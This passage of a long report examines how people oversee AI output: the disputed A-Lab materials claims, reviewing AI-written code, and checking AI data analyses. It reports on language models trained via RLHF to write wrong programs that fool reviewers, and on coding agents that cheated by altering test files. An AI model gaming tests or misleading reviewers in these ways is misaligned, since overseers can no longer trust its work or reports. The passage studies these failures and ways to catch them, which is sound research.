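A yield or a "success" label conveys even less. The A-Lab counted a synthesis as a success if the target made up more than half of the product. Leeman and colleagues call this standard anomalous in a field where chemists normally try to make a new material as pure as possible. The headline figure of 41 also included seven "partial successes", in which the target made up less than half. The yield is calculated from the fit, so if the software has missed a compound, the yield is wrong too.

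### Four shortfalls

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised objections on X soon after the paper appeared. Chemistry World reports that Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then suggested a fuller analysis. Their team posted the first version of *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis* (2024) on 8 January. They examined all 43 reported products, including two that had needed human help. Among the 36 that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, they found four kinds of shortfall, often more than one in the same compound. For example, Ba₂ZrSnO₆, an oxide of barium, zirconium and tin, had three.

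| Shortfall | Compounds affected, of 36 | In Ba₂ZrSnO₆ |
|---|---|---|
| Very poor fit | 18 | Several measured peaks have no counterpart in the calculated pattern |
| Fit uses a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | Zirconium and tin are mixed in the fit but ordered in the prediction |
| No evidence for the predicted order | 24 | Any peaks due to order would be very weak |
| Compound already in the ICSD | 3 | Not counted |

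In the predicted crystal, zirconium and tin atoms each have their own positions in a repeating arrangement. In a known compound with the same proportions, BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃, the two metals are mixed at random over a single set of positions, which chemists call compositional disorder. Leeman and colleagues refitted the pattern using only known substances and could account for all the obvious peaks. They estimated that the powder was 44% BaSnO₃ and 21% BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃ by weight. The rest was tin oxide and zirconium oxide, two of the starting materials, so the reaction had not finished.

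The structure file that the A-Lab team had published with their fit also described a disordered structure, so even a perfect fit to it would have been evidence for the known compound, not the predicted one. The diffraction pattern could not easily distinguish the two compounds either. An atom's X-ray scattering strength depends on its number of electrons, and zirconium and tin are similar enough that ordering them hardly changes the peaks.

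Leeman and colleagues accepted that three of the 43 products matched their predictions, but all three were already in the literature. The most convincing, CaFe₂P₂O₉, is a mineral that other researchers described in 2023, after the A-Lab team had submitted their paper, so it was a successful prediction but not a discovery.

### Errors in the plots and errors outside them

Half of the 36 full successes had fits so poor that a specialist could reject them by looking at the plot. In 16 of the other 18, the main problem was a lack of evidence for the predicted order, which a reader could recognise only by knowing about a disordered alternative. Catching some errors took both a careful look and outside knowledge.

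| Product | What the plot shows | What the reader needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃ | Several peaks that the fit leaves out | The pattern of chromium oxide, a common impurity, which explains them |
| Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂ | No strong peak at 17.9° | The predicted pattern, which has one there |
| MgTi₂NiO₆ | A pattern that would look almost the same with or without order | Knowledge of a disordered compound that fits adequately |
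| MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ | No data below 10° | The position of the deciding peak, 9.3° |

Errors are hardest for a reader to catch in cases like MgTi₂NiO₆, where a better fit would not have exposed them. Five of the products were lead-antimony oxides whose disordered forms chemists had described in the 1980s.

In Kozma's study, chemists who checked a drawing against a spectrum looked for the peaks that their proposed structure implied. A chemist claiming a new material also has to show that known materials do not explain the diffraction pattern equally well. This is especially important for complicated crystals, because a model with many adjustable quantities can fit a pattern closely and still be wrong.

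Some clues appear only when a reader compares several diffraction patterns. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that many of the A-Lab's products had identical patterns. The laboratory made variants of one compound by swapping some of its atoms, and the software treated each new composition as a new compound. Someone approving the products one at a time could easily miss that the patterns were identical.

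### The laboratory's reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. He conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples", but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. He also offered new data, which VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* describes as evidence that the compounds had the right ingredients. This evidence is weaker if the measurement averages over a whole sample, because a mixture of unreacted starting materials can contain the same elements in the same proportions as the target.

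On 19 January 2026, more than two years after the paper, *Nature* published an *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues. They explain that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". In the paper's title, "inorganic materials" has replaced "novel materials". The team also refined the patterns again by hand, and reviewers checked this work. They removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, from the count because they had included it in the training data by mistake. Of the remaining 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive, so the success rate fell from 71% (41 of 58) to 63% (36 of 57). A one-line summary in the PubMed Central copy still credits the laboratory with 41 novel compounds.

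These 36 are not the same group as the 36 full successes that Leeman and colleagues examined. Szymanski and colleagues say that they could fit each of the 36 patterns satisfactorily only by including the target, but that many of these confirmed samples also contain prominent by-products. They count a synthesis as successful if it produces the target in ordered or partly disordered form. Their supplement now lists earlier reports of the same or related compounds, including a 1996 paper on the disordered form of Ba₂ZrSnO₆.

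The critics were right about novelty, and the A-Lab team in effect conceded this in their correction. Whether the robots made the intended compounds is harder to judge. The team had the original data, while their critics worked from published images, but the team were also assessing their own work. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as the intended compound. A disordered product is an error if the target is the ordered crystal in the database, but a success if any version with the right composition and basic structure will do. Leeman and colleagues reject the looser standard because order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties, which are often the reason for making the material.

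### What reviewers faced, and what the published patterns allowed

*Nature*'s reviewers approved the paper before any of this came out. They probably missed the problems partly because there was so much to check. To reject a single product, a reviewer had to find its plot in the supplement, notice a problem and search for known compounds that might explain the pattern. Even Leeman and colleagues did not publish new fits for all 43 products, arguing that the burden of proof lay with the A-Lab team. The paper also combined robotics, machine learning and crystallography, and few reviewers could judge all three.

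The test for novelty, absence from the ICSD, may also have been falsely reassuring, because the catalogue lacks many known compounds, especially disordered ones. The Materials Project contains no disordered structures, because the usual computations cannot easily handle a position that two elements share. None of this explains why the reviewers accepted the 18 very poor fits, which a crystallographer who looked at the plots would probably have questioned.

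Outsiders could challenge the claims because the team had published the plots and structure files. Leeman and colleagues had to recover the measurements from images, and their software had trouble picking out the green dots that marked the measured pattern, so they traced the calculated line and the difference curve and added the two. Leeman and colleagues do not present their fits as definitive, because the recovered data were less accurate than the originals and they had to estimate the instrument's effect on peak shapes. But the data were good enough to test other explanations, and the structure files showed substitutions that were not visible in the plots alone. If the team had released only yields, nobody outside the laboratory could have tested those explanations or found the substitutions.

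The corrected paper includes the refined patterns, both with and without manual intervention, so readers can now compare the software's conclusions with those the team reached by hand. The diffractometer's scan still begins at 10°, however, so the deciding peak for MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ remains unmeasured. Synthesizing a material again can provide evidence beyond what is in the existing data. Yamamoto and colleagues, whose work the critique cites, made another of the A-Lab's targets, Ba₆Na₂Ta₂V₂O₁₇, and found that its atoms were arranged differently from the prediction.

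### Overseeing a laboratory that runs overnight

The A-Lab now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026). An AI agent interprets results and proposes the next experiments, while people set the research direction and check what the machines produce. If a rack jams or a sample spills at night, a graduate student gets an alert and can look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem from bed.

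Those alerts concern the machinery. Over a year and a half and 2,455 samples, Szymanski and colleagues recorded problems in about 3.9% of operations, all of which were mechanical faults or communication failures between devices. A misread diffraction pattern is neither, so the robots would carry on as normal, and an overseer who waited for an alert would make an omission error.

Some researchers are giving people a planned role in interpreting the data. *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) pairs software that identifies compounds with people who reason about the results with AI assistance. Another remaining problem is that compounds presented as new may already be known. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites a paper by Juelsholt from the same year, which reports that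 MatterGen, an AI model that generates crystal structures, predicted compounds that were already in its training data.

Checking by hand is also slow. A scan at the A-Lab takes eight minutes, but a careful refinement by a specialist can take far longer. Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people have to analyse every sample, and they suggest that a better interface between people and machines could help. Such an interface could show the best fit using only known compounds beside the fit that includes the target, and mark the peaks where the two differ. For Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂, it could also show the strong peak that is predicted but missing from the measured pattern. It would help much less with MgTi₂NiO₆, where the two patterns are nearly the same and the overseer would need a different kind of measurement.

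## Program code read and run by programmers

A chemist who doubts one of the A-Lab's products needs a careful refinement or a new measurement, but a programmer who doubts an AI assistant's program can often run it in seconds. The assistant writes the code, but the computer produces the output, so the output is an independent display that can contradict the assistant's claims about the program. However, each run shows only what the program does with one input, which somebody has to choose.

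### Exact meaning, tests and changes

Code has an exact meaning, which prose often lacks. An instruction to "return the most common pair of letters" leaves open what should happen when two pairs are equally common. A program that carries out the instruction will handle a tie in a specific way, even if its author never thought about ties. A reviewer can therefore find out what the program does with a tie, though not whether the user wanted that.

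Programmers can also turn a check into a unit test, a few lines of code that run part of a program on a chosen input and compare the result with the right answer. Writing a test takes some effort, but rerunning it takes almost none. But tests cover only the inputs someone thought of, and most programs have no formal proof to cover the rest.

When someone changes a program, reviewers usually look at a diff, which shows the lines that differ from the previous version. This saves them from rereading thousands of lines, but they can miss an error caused by how a new line affects unchanged code elsewhere.

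Code also contains comments, which explain it to readers in prose. The computer ignores them, so a comment can be false without changing what the program does. Some characters can also make the text on a screen differ from what a compiler (the software that translates code for the computer) processes, and many code editors now warn about them.

### A function that passes two tests

Someone who cannot read code has to judge a program by its output, but a programmer can combine several kinds of check. Suppose an assistant has to write a function that finds the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a word and, if there is a tie, returns the pair that comes first alphabetically. It writes this:

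```python
# Returns the most common pair of letters.
# If pairs tie, returns the first alphabetically.
def most_common_pair(word):
    counts = {}
    for i in range(len(word) - 1):
        pair = word[i:i+2]
        counts[pair] = counts.get(pair, 0) + 1
    best = None
    for pair in counts:
        if best is None or counts[pair] > counts[best]:
            best = pair
    return best
```

The first loop counts the pairs. The second goes through them in the order they first appeared in the word and replaces the current best only when it finds a higher count.

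| Input | Counts | Function returns | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cocoa | co 2, oc 1, oa 1 | co | co |
| banana | ba 1, an 2, na 2 | an | an |
| tartar | ta 2, ar 2, rt 1 | ta | ar |

A reviewer who tests only "cocoa" and "banana" will see two correct answers. The "banana" result is especially misleading because the word contains a tie between "an" and "na". The function gets it right by luck, since "an" comes first in both the word and the alphabet. A test fails only with an input such as "tartar", where the two orders differ.

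A reviewer can find the error by reading the code, without running it on any input. The `>` sign keeps the earlier pair when the counts are equal, and no line compares pairs alphabetically. But the reviewer has to notice that a step is missing, and the comment at the top makes it easy to assume the step is there.

Tracing displays the values a program computes as it runs. For the input "banana", a trace shows "an" and "na" tied at 2, which should prompt the reviewer to ask why the function chose "an". A trace for "cocoa" shows no such tie, so it would not prompt that question.

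A diff would help only if an earlier version had been correct. The function works if the second loop begins `for pair in sorted(counts)`. If the assistant had deleted `sorted` while tidying up, the diff would mark that line. A function written from scratch has no earlier version to compare it with.

### Training on a stand-in for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether ordinary training can produce errors that reviewers are more likely to miss, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and then developers train the language model to earn high predicted ratings.

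For programming, the team started with a small open model that they had trained on reference solutions to algorithm problems. Each problem came with an average of 34 unit tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. The team had too few human ratings to train a rating model. Reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team instead rewarded the model whenever its program passed the problem's two simplest tests. This reward agreed with reviewers' verdicts almost as well as reviewers agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

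Ten computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program, could write their own tests and run the code, and earned more for correct verdicts.

After the training, the reviewers' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, so their hit rate fell from 70.4% to 52.1%.

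Nearly all the reviewers' extra approvals went to wrong programs. Their approval rate rose by 14.3 points and their error rate by 14.4, while the share of correct programs hardly changed. If the reviewers had simply become more lenient, they would also have accepted more correct programs, which would have offset some of the errors. Assuming a steady false-alarm rate, the fall in the hit rate amounts to a drop in d′ of about 0.48.

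The reviewers put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 on the others, and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten reviewers made more errors on the trained model's programs, although with so few people the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The reviewers did keep some doubt, since the training mostly increased the number of wrong programs that they called correct with 75% confidence rather than 100%.

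The reviewers' comments suggest that the training weakened several of their checks. Wrong programs passed the reviewers' own tests more often and had fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first. The programs were also harder to read, because their logic was more complicated and less of it was split into separate functions. A reviewer who could not follow a program had to depend more on testing, which the training had targeted. In one case, a program from the trained model passed about 27% of the full tests but all of the reviewer's. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full tests but failed the reviewer's first one.

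A detection method that examines a model's internal activity did little better than chance on these programs, though it was almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them.

### Training on correctness, and training on prose

Any further training might have made the programs harder to judge, so Wen and colleagues also trained a model that was rewarded only for passing every test. Reviewers judged its output on 160 of the 250 problems. More of its programs were correct, and false acceptance rose much less than with the two-test reward. Reviewers also became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better. This points to the weak reward as the cause and to stronger tests as a remedy where developers can write them, though many real tasks do not come with 34 reliable tests.

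The experiment also had a prose arm, in which a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The team used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses.

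| Output and training reward | Reviewers' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Prose, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Prose, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Reviewers of prose accepted more wrong outputs at the start than the programmers did, and the increase was larger, at about 24 points compared with 18. Being able to run the code may have protected the programmers, but the gap could have many other causes because the two arms used different people, tasks, time limits and rewards. Someone who guessed between two answers would also accept about half of the wrong ones.

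### What later work found

The prose arm has more serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's software in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it cut the passages so short during training that about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages at all. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, but it can still learn to write answers that sound correct.

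They then retrained a model using the general-preference reward, with the full passages, a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's accuracy had not improved. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not test the other reward model or repeat any of the work with human reviewers. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, but the paper does not mention this.

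The faults in the programming arm are milder. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs, but they did not retrain the programming model to test this.

The main programming result seems more secure than the prose one. The weak reward was intentional and the paper describes it, and a length limit doesn't obviously explain why wrong programs passed the reviewers' own tests. The finding of lower readability is more doubtful. The effect size comes from one small model and ten students, so it is not an estimate of how often reviewers of current systems are fooled.

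Newer coding agents also exploit weak tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) put agents in an environment where they could easily cheat, for example by altering the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code cheated explicitly, and Google's Gemini CLI also misbehaved. An AI judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases, while tests the agents had not seen improved detection only slightly. These agents got past automatic tests rather than persuading a person, but an overseer who sees only a message that all tests passed would still be misled. An overseer who reads the diff could see that a test file had changed.

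### Live values beside the code

Tracing usually requires a programmer to decide which values matter, add commands to print them, run the program and match the output to the code. Live programming removes most of that work by showing the values beside each line and updating them as the programmer edits. The computer calculates these values, so they are as independent of the assistant as any other output.

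Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, tested this with 17 people, mostly students. Eight had live values, and nine had only a button to run the code. One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string, with ties broken alphabetically as in the example above. All five AI suggestions the participants received were wrong.

Three of the nine people without live values accepted a program that broke ties incorrectly. One never ran it. The other two tried a single suggestion on the supplied input and didn't notice that two pairs had the same count. One of them had chosen the suggestion partly because a comment said it resolved ties alphabetically. Nobody with live values made this mistake. In a second task, filling gaps in a table of data about dogs, three people without live values ran out of time before they could decide whether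 the suggestions were right, which happened to nobody with live values.

With so few participants, neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.206 for each task). The way participants found the tie is better evidence that the display helped. Five of the eight with live values found it by looking at intermediate values, compared with one of the eight without live values, after excluding a participant who had written the code from scratch.

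Participants with live values also read less. In the table task, they spent a median of 14% of their time in the suggestions panel, compared with 30% for the others, and reported less mental effort. Reading less is helpful if the program only has to work once, on the data in front of the user, which is how participants saw this task. It is riskier if the program must handle any input, because correct values for "cocoa" don't show whether the program works for "tartar".

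The same limit applies to programs shaped to win approval. If training has made a wrong program behave well on simple inputs, live values for a simple input will probably look right at every line. A reviewer would need to test more difficult inputs, although live values reduce the effort each test takes. The method also works best on short, self-contained programs, since a large one produces more values than anyone can read.

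### Highlighting doubtful code

Another way to make checking easier is to highlight the parts of a program most likely to be wrong. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues asked 30 programmers to correct AI-written answers to three short problems, with ten minutes for each. Each programmer worked once without highlighting and once with each of two kinds of highlighting.

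One kind marked tokens to which the language model had given a low probability. A model may give a variable's name a low probability simply because many other names would do, so these marks did not necessarily indicate doubt about correctness. The other kind marked tokens that people were likely to edit, based on changes that an earlier group of programmers had made to the same answers.

| Result | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
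|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Missed an edge case in one problem | 2 of 11 people | 3 of 10 | 3 of 9 |

Programmers were significantly faster when highlights marked code likely to be edited than when they marked low-probability code. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The likely-edit highlights were close to the best that such a tool could offer, because other people had already corrected the programs being marked. A tool for new code would have to predict the corrections.

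The edge case occurred in a program that converts numbers to base 7. The likely-edit display highlighted a single unwanted zero, and deleting it was enough to pass all the tests available to participants. The program would still fail on one kind of input that neither the highlight nor the tests pointed to. People missed this at similar rates in all three conditions, so the highlight did not clearly cause the omission. But those who missed it with the likely-edit highlight submitted their answers sooner, after an average of 6.8 minutes, compared with 7.5 without highlights and 9.1 with low-probability ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest this may be a sign of overreliance, though the evidence comes from only eight people.

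Highlights can steer attention. Programmers left 35% of the tokens likely to be edited unchanged when the display marked them, and 54% of the same tokens when it did not. Marking low-probability tokens made little difference: programmers left 74% unchanged with the marks and 77% without. The participants seem to have ignored marks that didn't correspond to plausible errors, which limits the harm from a bad highlight but also makes it of little use.

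### Review comments written by an AI

Unlike a highlight, a review comment explains what might be wrong as well as showing where to look. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 short programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers with professional experience. The developers did some reviews unaided, started others from a review by GPT-4, and started the rest from a list of every planted problem, which they believed an AI had produced.

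| Result | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems reported | Median 50% | Median 50% | Usually 100% |
| Problems of any kind reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that the reviews covered in total | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers who started from a GPT-4 review added few of the others. They kept most of its comments and focused on the lines it mentioned. GPT-4 missed some serious faults, including one program's use of base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

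The extra problems in GPT-4's reviews were mostly minor. Two other developers rated the severity of the problems from 1 to 3. The planted ones averaged 2.2 and GPT-4's additions averaged 1.6. Even the planted problems would mostly make a program harder to maintain rather than make it give wrong results. The two developers' ratings agreed only modestly.

Even the complete review saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Its comments were all correct and developers accepted nearly all of them, so the experiment does not show how often they would accept a false one. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing an AI's review only after reviewers have submitted their own. That might preserve the wider search, though the veterinary radiologists who judged X-rays first hardly used the AI's advice afterwards.

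*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports a trial at Google in July 2023 in which about half of the company's developers received automated comments on whether code followed recommended practices. The comments had no significant effect on how long reviews took, how much time developers actively spent on them or how many rounds of discussion they needed. Developers who received the comments wrote code slightly faster, perhaps because they had to consult the documentation less often.

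AI reviewers have improved a great deal since these experiments. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested them on 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The best system, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in one of its top five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older.

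Human reviewers originally missed some of those bugs, which were found only after the change became part of the software. The best system caught 64.2% of them, so a current AI reviewer could apparently find many errors that people miss. However, the benchmark doesn't measure the effort of reading the system's other comments. A system may make four false or trivial comments for each real bug and still get full marks, though a person has to read them all.

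The AI reviewers did worse on private company code and on bugs that could be understood only by looking beyond the changed lines. They also seldom ran the code; Opus 5 did so in fewer than 10% of its steps. Yang and colleagues found cases in which a comment or description misled AI reviewers. Ferdowsi's participant was misled in the same way by the comment about ties. A human overseer who relies on an AI reviewer may therefore get a second opinion based partly on the first assistant's account.

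### Labels and the cost of review

Review tools can also show who wrote a change and whether AI helped. Disclosing AI use might make reviewers more careful, or it might prejudice them against the code. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained a total of eight seeded bugs. A line in the description stated whether the author had used AI, and the display gave the author's rank as junior or very senior.

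The AI label made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or its author, or to the number of comments engineers wrote. The junior label lowered ratings of the code's quality, readability and security, even though the code was identical. Earlier studies had found a penalty for using AI. Butler and colleagues think this penalty may disappear where AI is routine, and nearly 98% of their participants used AI to write code. Some engineers may also have overlooked the label; the researchers did not check directly whether they had read it.

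The experiment measured ratings and numbers of comments rather than the share of bugs that engineers found, so a label could still have affected that share. But nothing in the results suggests that experienced users will look harder if they are told AI was involved. The effect of rank is a reason to be careful about what else the screen shows, since a senior engineer's name on AI-written code could make an error seem less likely.

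Labels also leave the checking to the reviewer. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about changes written largely by AI. They distinguish a correct change from a reviewable one, which comes with enough explanation, evidence and human involvement to be worth a reviewer's time. Having an AI write code may remove most of the effort of writing it but does not necessarily reduce the effort of reviewing it.

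The respondents did not reject AI-written changes outright, but they were more willing to review one if it was limited in scope, had a reason that made sense for the project, and came with evidence beyond the standard automatic tests. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code afterwards. These were opinions about hypothetical and remembered cases, so they do not show that such conditions help reviewers catch more errors. They do show that when an assistant submits a change without meeting these conditions, the reviewer has to work out its purpose, devise the tests and find out who will fix the code if it fails.

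## Data analyses checked by people who do not program

A manager who asks an AI assistant to analyse sales figures may get an answer produced by code they can't read. The code sets out the calculation exactly, but the manager has to judge it from something else, such as a summary, table, diagram or chart. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) report that 18 of 26 marketing and sales professionals used tools like ChatGPT to analyse data at least weekly.

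### One faulty join in five forms

Suppose a shop manager asks an AI assistant for total sales by region. The shop has one table of orders and another of customers and their regions, so the assistant joins the two by matching customer codes. Customer B is in the customer table twice because someone added a new row when B's phone number changed, so the join pairs each of B's orders with both rows.

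| Order | Customer | Region | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | North | £100 |
| 2 | B | South | £250 |
| 2 | B | South | £250 |
| 3 | B | South | £150 |
| 3 | B | South | £150 |
| 4 | C | North | £200 |

The four orders come to £700, but the six joined rows come to £1,100. Sales in the South appear as £800 when they should be £400. The assistant's code might look like this:

```python
merged = orders.merge(customers, on="customer")
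sales = merged.groupby("region")["amount"].sum()
sales.plot.bar()
```

Even a programmer can't find the error from these lines alone, because they give the right answer whenever each customer has only one row in the customer table. The programmer would also have to check that table for duplicates.

| Form | What the manager sees | Sign of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The three lines above | None without the data |
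| Plain-language summary | "I matched each order to its customer's region and added up the sales" | None |
| Intermediate table | The six joined rows | Orders 2 and 3 appear twice |
| Diagram of operations | Orders (4 rows) → join (6 rows) → totals (2 rows) | The join adds two rows |
| Chart | Bars of £300 and £800 | None, unless the manager knows roughly what the South sells |

The table, the row counts and the chart are independent displays, but the assistant wrote the summary. The summary describes the plan accurately, which makes it hard to fault.

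Repeated orders are easy to see in six rows but not in 60,000. The manager can still check the row count at any size, but has to know that this join should not add rows. Some joins should, such as one that matches each order to the several items in it. The row counts can also match even when orders are repeated. If the shop had two more orders from customers missing from the customer table, this join would drop those orders while still repeating others, so six rows would go in and six would come out.

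An automatic check doesn't rely on anyone noticing the error. In pandas, the Python library used here, adding `validate="many_to_one"` to the join stops the program if any customer has more than one row. The manager can also check without code by adding up the original orders in a spreadsheet and comparing the total with the sum of the bars.

### What business users caught

Virk and Liu tested how well people can judge an analysis from a plain-language description. They recruited ten graduates who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. Each person judged eight analyses, which used 27 weeks of data from an imaginary television company to answer questions such as what causes sudden peaks in sales. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, wrote and ran the code, then described the methods and results. Virk and Liu corrected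 any descriptions that did not match the code.

The participants had good reason to check carefully. Every task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and they had to restate its methods in their own words. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee. Even so, they did not consistently catch any of the flaws. Only one person noticed many of them, and everyone missed some that could lead to a bad decision.

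The survey gives no overall hit rate, which would be hard to define because participants listed shortcomings freely and an analysis can always be improved. Results for individual flaws are more informative. Five of the ten participants noticed that an analysis meant to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 tried only $1,000. Most overlooked that the analysis of sales peaks ignored holidays, although marketers know that holidays matter. No participant objected when another analysis looked for the best level of spending only within the range the company had already tried.

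Lack of technical knowledge explains only some of these misses. Participants sometimes criticised technical steps correctly, and about 41% of the flaws they named could be found without technical or marketing expertise. They were better at spotting faulty logic than at noticing omissions. Similarly, experienced mammogram readers resisted false marks but missed unmarked cancers.

In a second survey, Virk and Liu tried to make the AI's decisions easier to see. Eighteen similar people judged new responses that set out the analysis in separate steps. In half of each person's tasks, each step also came with two alternatives the AI could have chosen. Eight of nine people noticed the single price when shown only the steps, compared with four of nine when also shown alternatives. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance.

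Of the other tasks, people found more flaws with the alternatives on four and fewer on three. Where the alternatives helped, the extra flaws had little to do with them, so they may have prompted people to think harder without telling them what to look for. Some alternatives pointed directly to a flaw but still made little difference. For example, one analysis reported that its sales forecasts had a mean squared error of about 134 million, a number that means little to most readers. One of the alternatives was R², which expresses a model's fit as a percentage. A reader could also take the square root, about 11,600, to get a typical error in the same units as sales, but would then need to know whether that is large for this company.

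Every analysis contained at least one flaw, so neither survey measured false alarms. Some participants did raise invalid objections, including one who wanted to use more data for testing a model than for training it. The AI model was also much weaker than current ones, but the problem has not disappeared. *MUSE* (2026) tested data-analysis agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found that they made mistakes similar to those of human practitioners.

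These results probably make plain-language descriptions look more useful than they are, because Virk and Liu had checked that each one matched the code. An ordinary summary can misdescribe the calculation as well as hide a poor choice. An assistant trained to win approval might also learn to leave out whichever step readers tend to question, and someone who can't read the code couldn't tell from the summary.

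### Moving between procedure and data

Trained analysts use several representations together. In an earlier study, *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 people with data-analysis experience at a large software company check AI-written analyses. Thirteen knew at most the basics of programming. The screen showed the AI's explanation and code on one side and the original data, the intermediate tables and a summary of each column on the other.

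Participants usually began with the procedure, asking what the AI had done. When something looked wrong, they tended to check whether the data made sense. They might also open the table a step produced to understand that step, or go back to the code to understand a puzzling value in a table.

One analysis had an error much like the faulty join. Asked how many flights each airline had into a city, the AI counted rows in a table of bookings, where one flight could take up many rows. It also filtered the data in the wrong order. One participant noticed an issue from the written explanation alone and then turned to the tables. Readers can evidently catch an error from prose if it describes the step in enough detail and they know what a row stands for.

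Gu and colleagues wanted to observe how people work, so their study doesn't report how often participants caught errors. They also prepared many of the intermediate tables themselves, often by splitting up code that performed several operations at once. An assistant's code may go straight from the raw data to the answer, leaving no intermediate tables to inspect.

### Diagrams of operations and smaller steps

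*WaitGPT* (2024) describes a system that draws a diagram of a data analysis as it runs. Ordinary software reads the AI assistant's code, picks out operations such as filtering, sorting and joining, and draws each as a box. It also adds commands that record the size of the table after each step. A small grid that moves along the diagram grows or shrinks with the table, and users can click a box to see the data. In the paper's example, a lecturer notices that a join has lost some rows and changes it to match on student numbers.

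Twelve postgraduate students tested the system on ten analyses, six of which contained a mistake by the AI. For some of the analyses they had the diagram, and for the others they had only code with a comment explaining each step. Six people judged each analysis in each form. The published success rates correspond to these counts:

| The AI's mistake | Caught with the diagram | Caught with code only |
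|---|---|---|
| Sorted numbers stored as text | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Left out a grouping condition | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Left out a filter | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Failed to remove duplicates (two analyses) | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Combined values wrongly | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| All six mistakes | 24 of 36 | 21 of 36 |

People caught 67% of the mistakes with the diagram and 58% without it, and the whole gain came from the sorting mistake. Sorting numbers as text puts 1,000 before 200, which anyone can see in the table, and *WaitGPT* credits the result to easy access to the data. For the other five mistakes, people caught the error in 19 of 30 cases both with and without the diagram. The diagram didn't save time either, as people took an average of about 141 seconds to judge an analysis with it and 136 without.

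Duplicates were still hard to see because the AI had left out a step, and a diagram shows only the operations that are in the program. The missing filter was hard to see for the same reason. The task was to find the ten highest-paid current employees, and the AI had included people on leave. Only a reader who thought about what "current" meant would look for a filter that excluded them.

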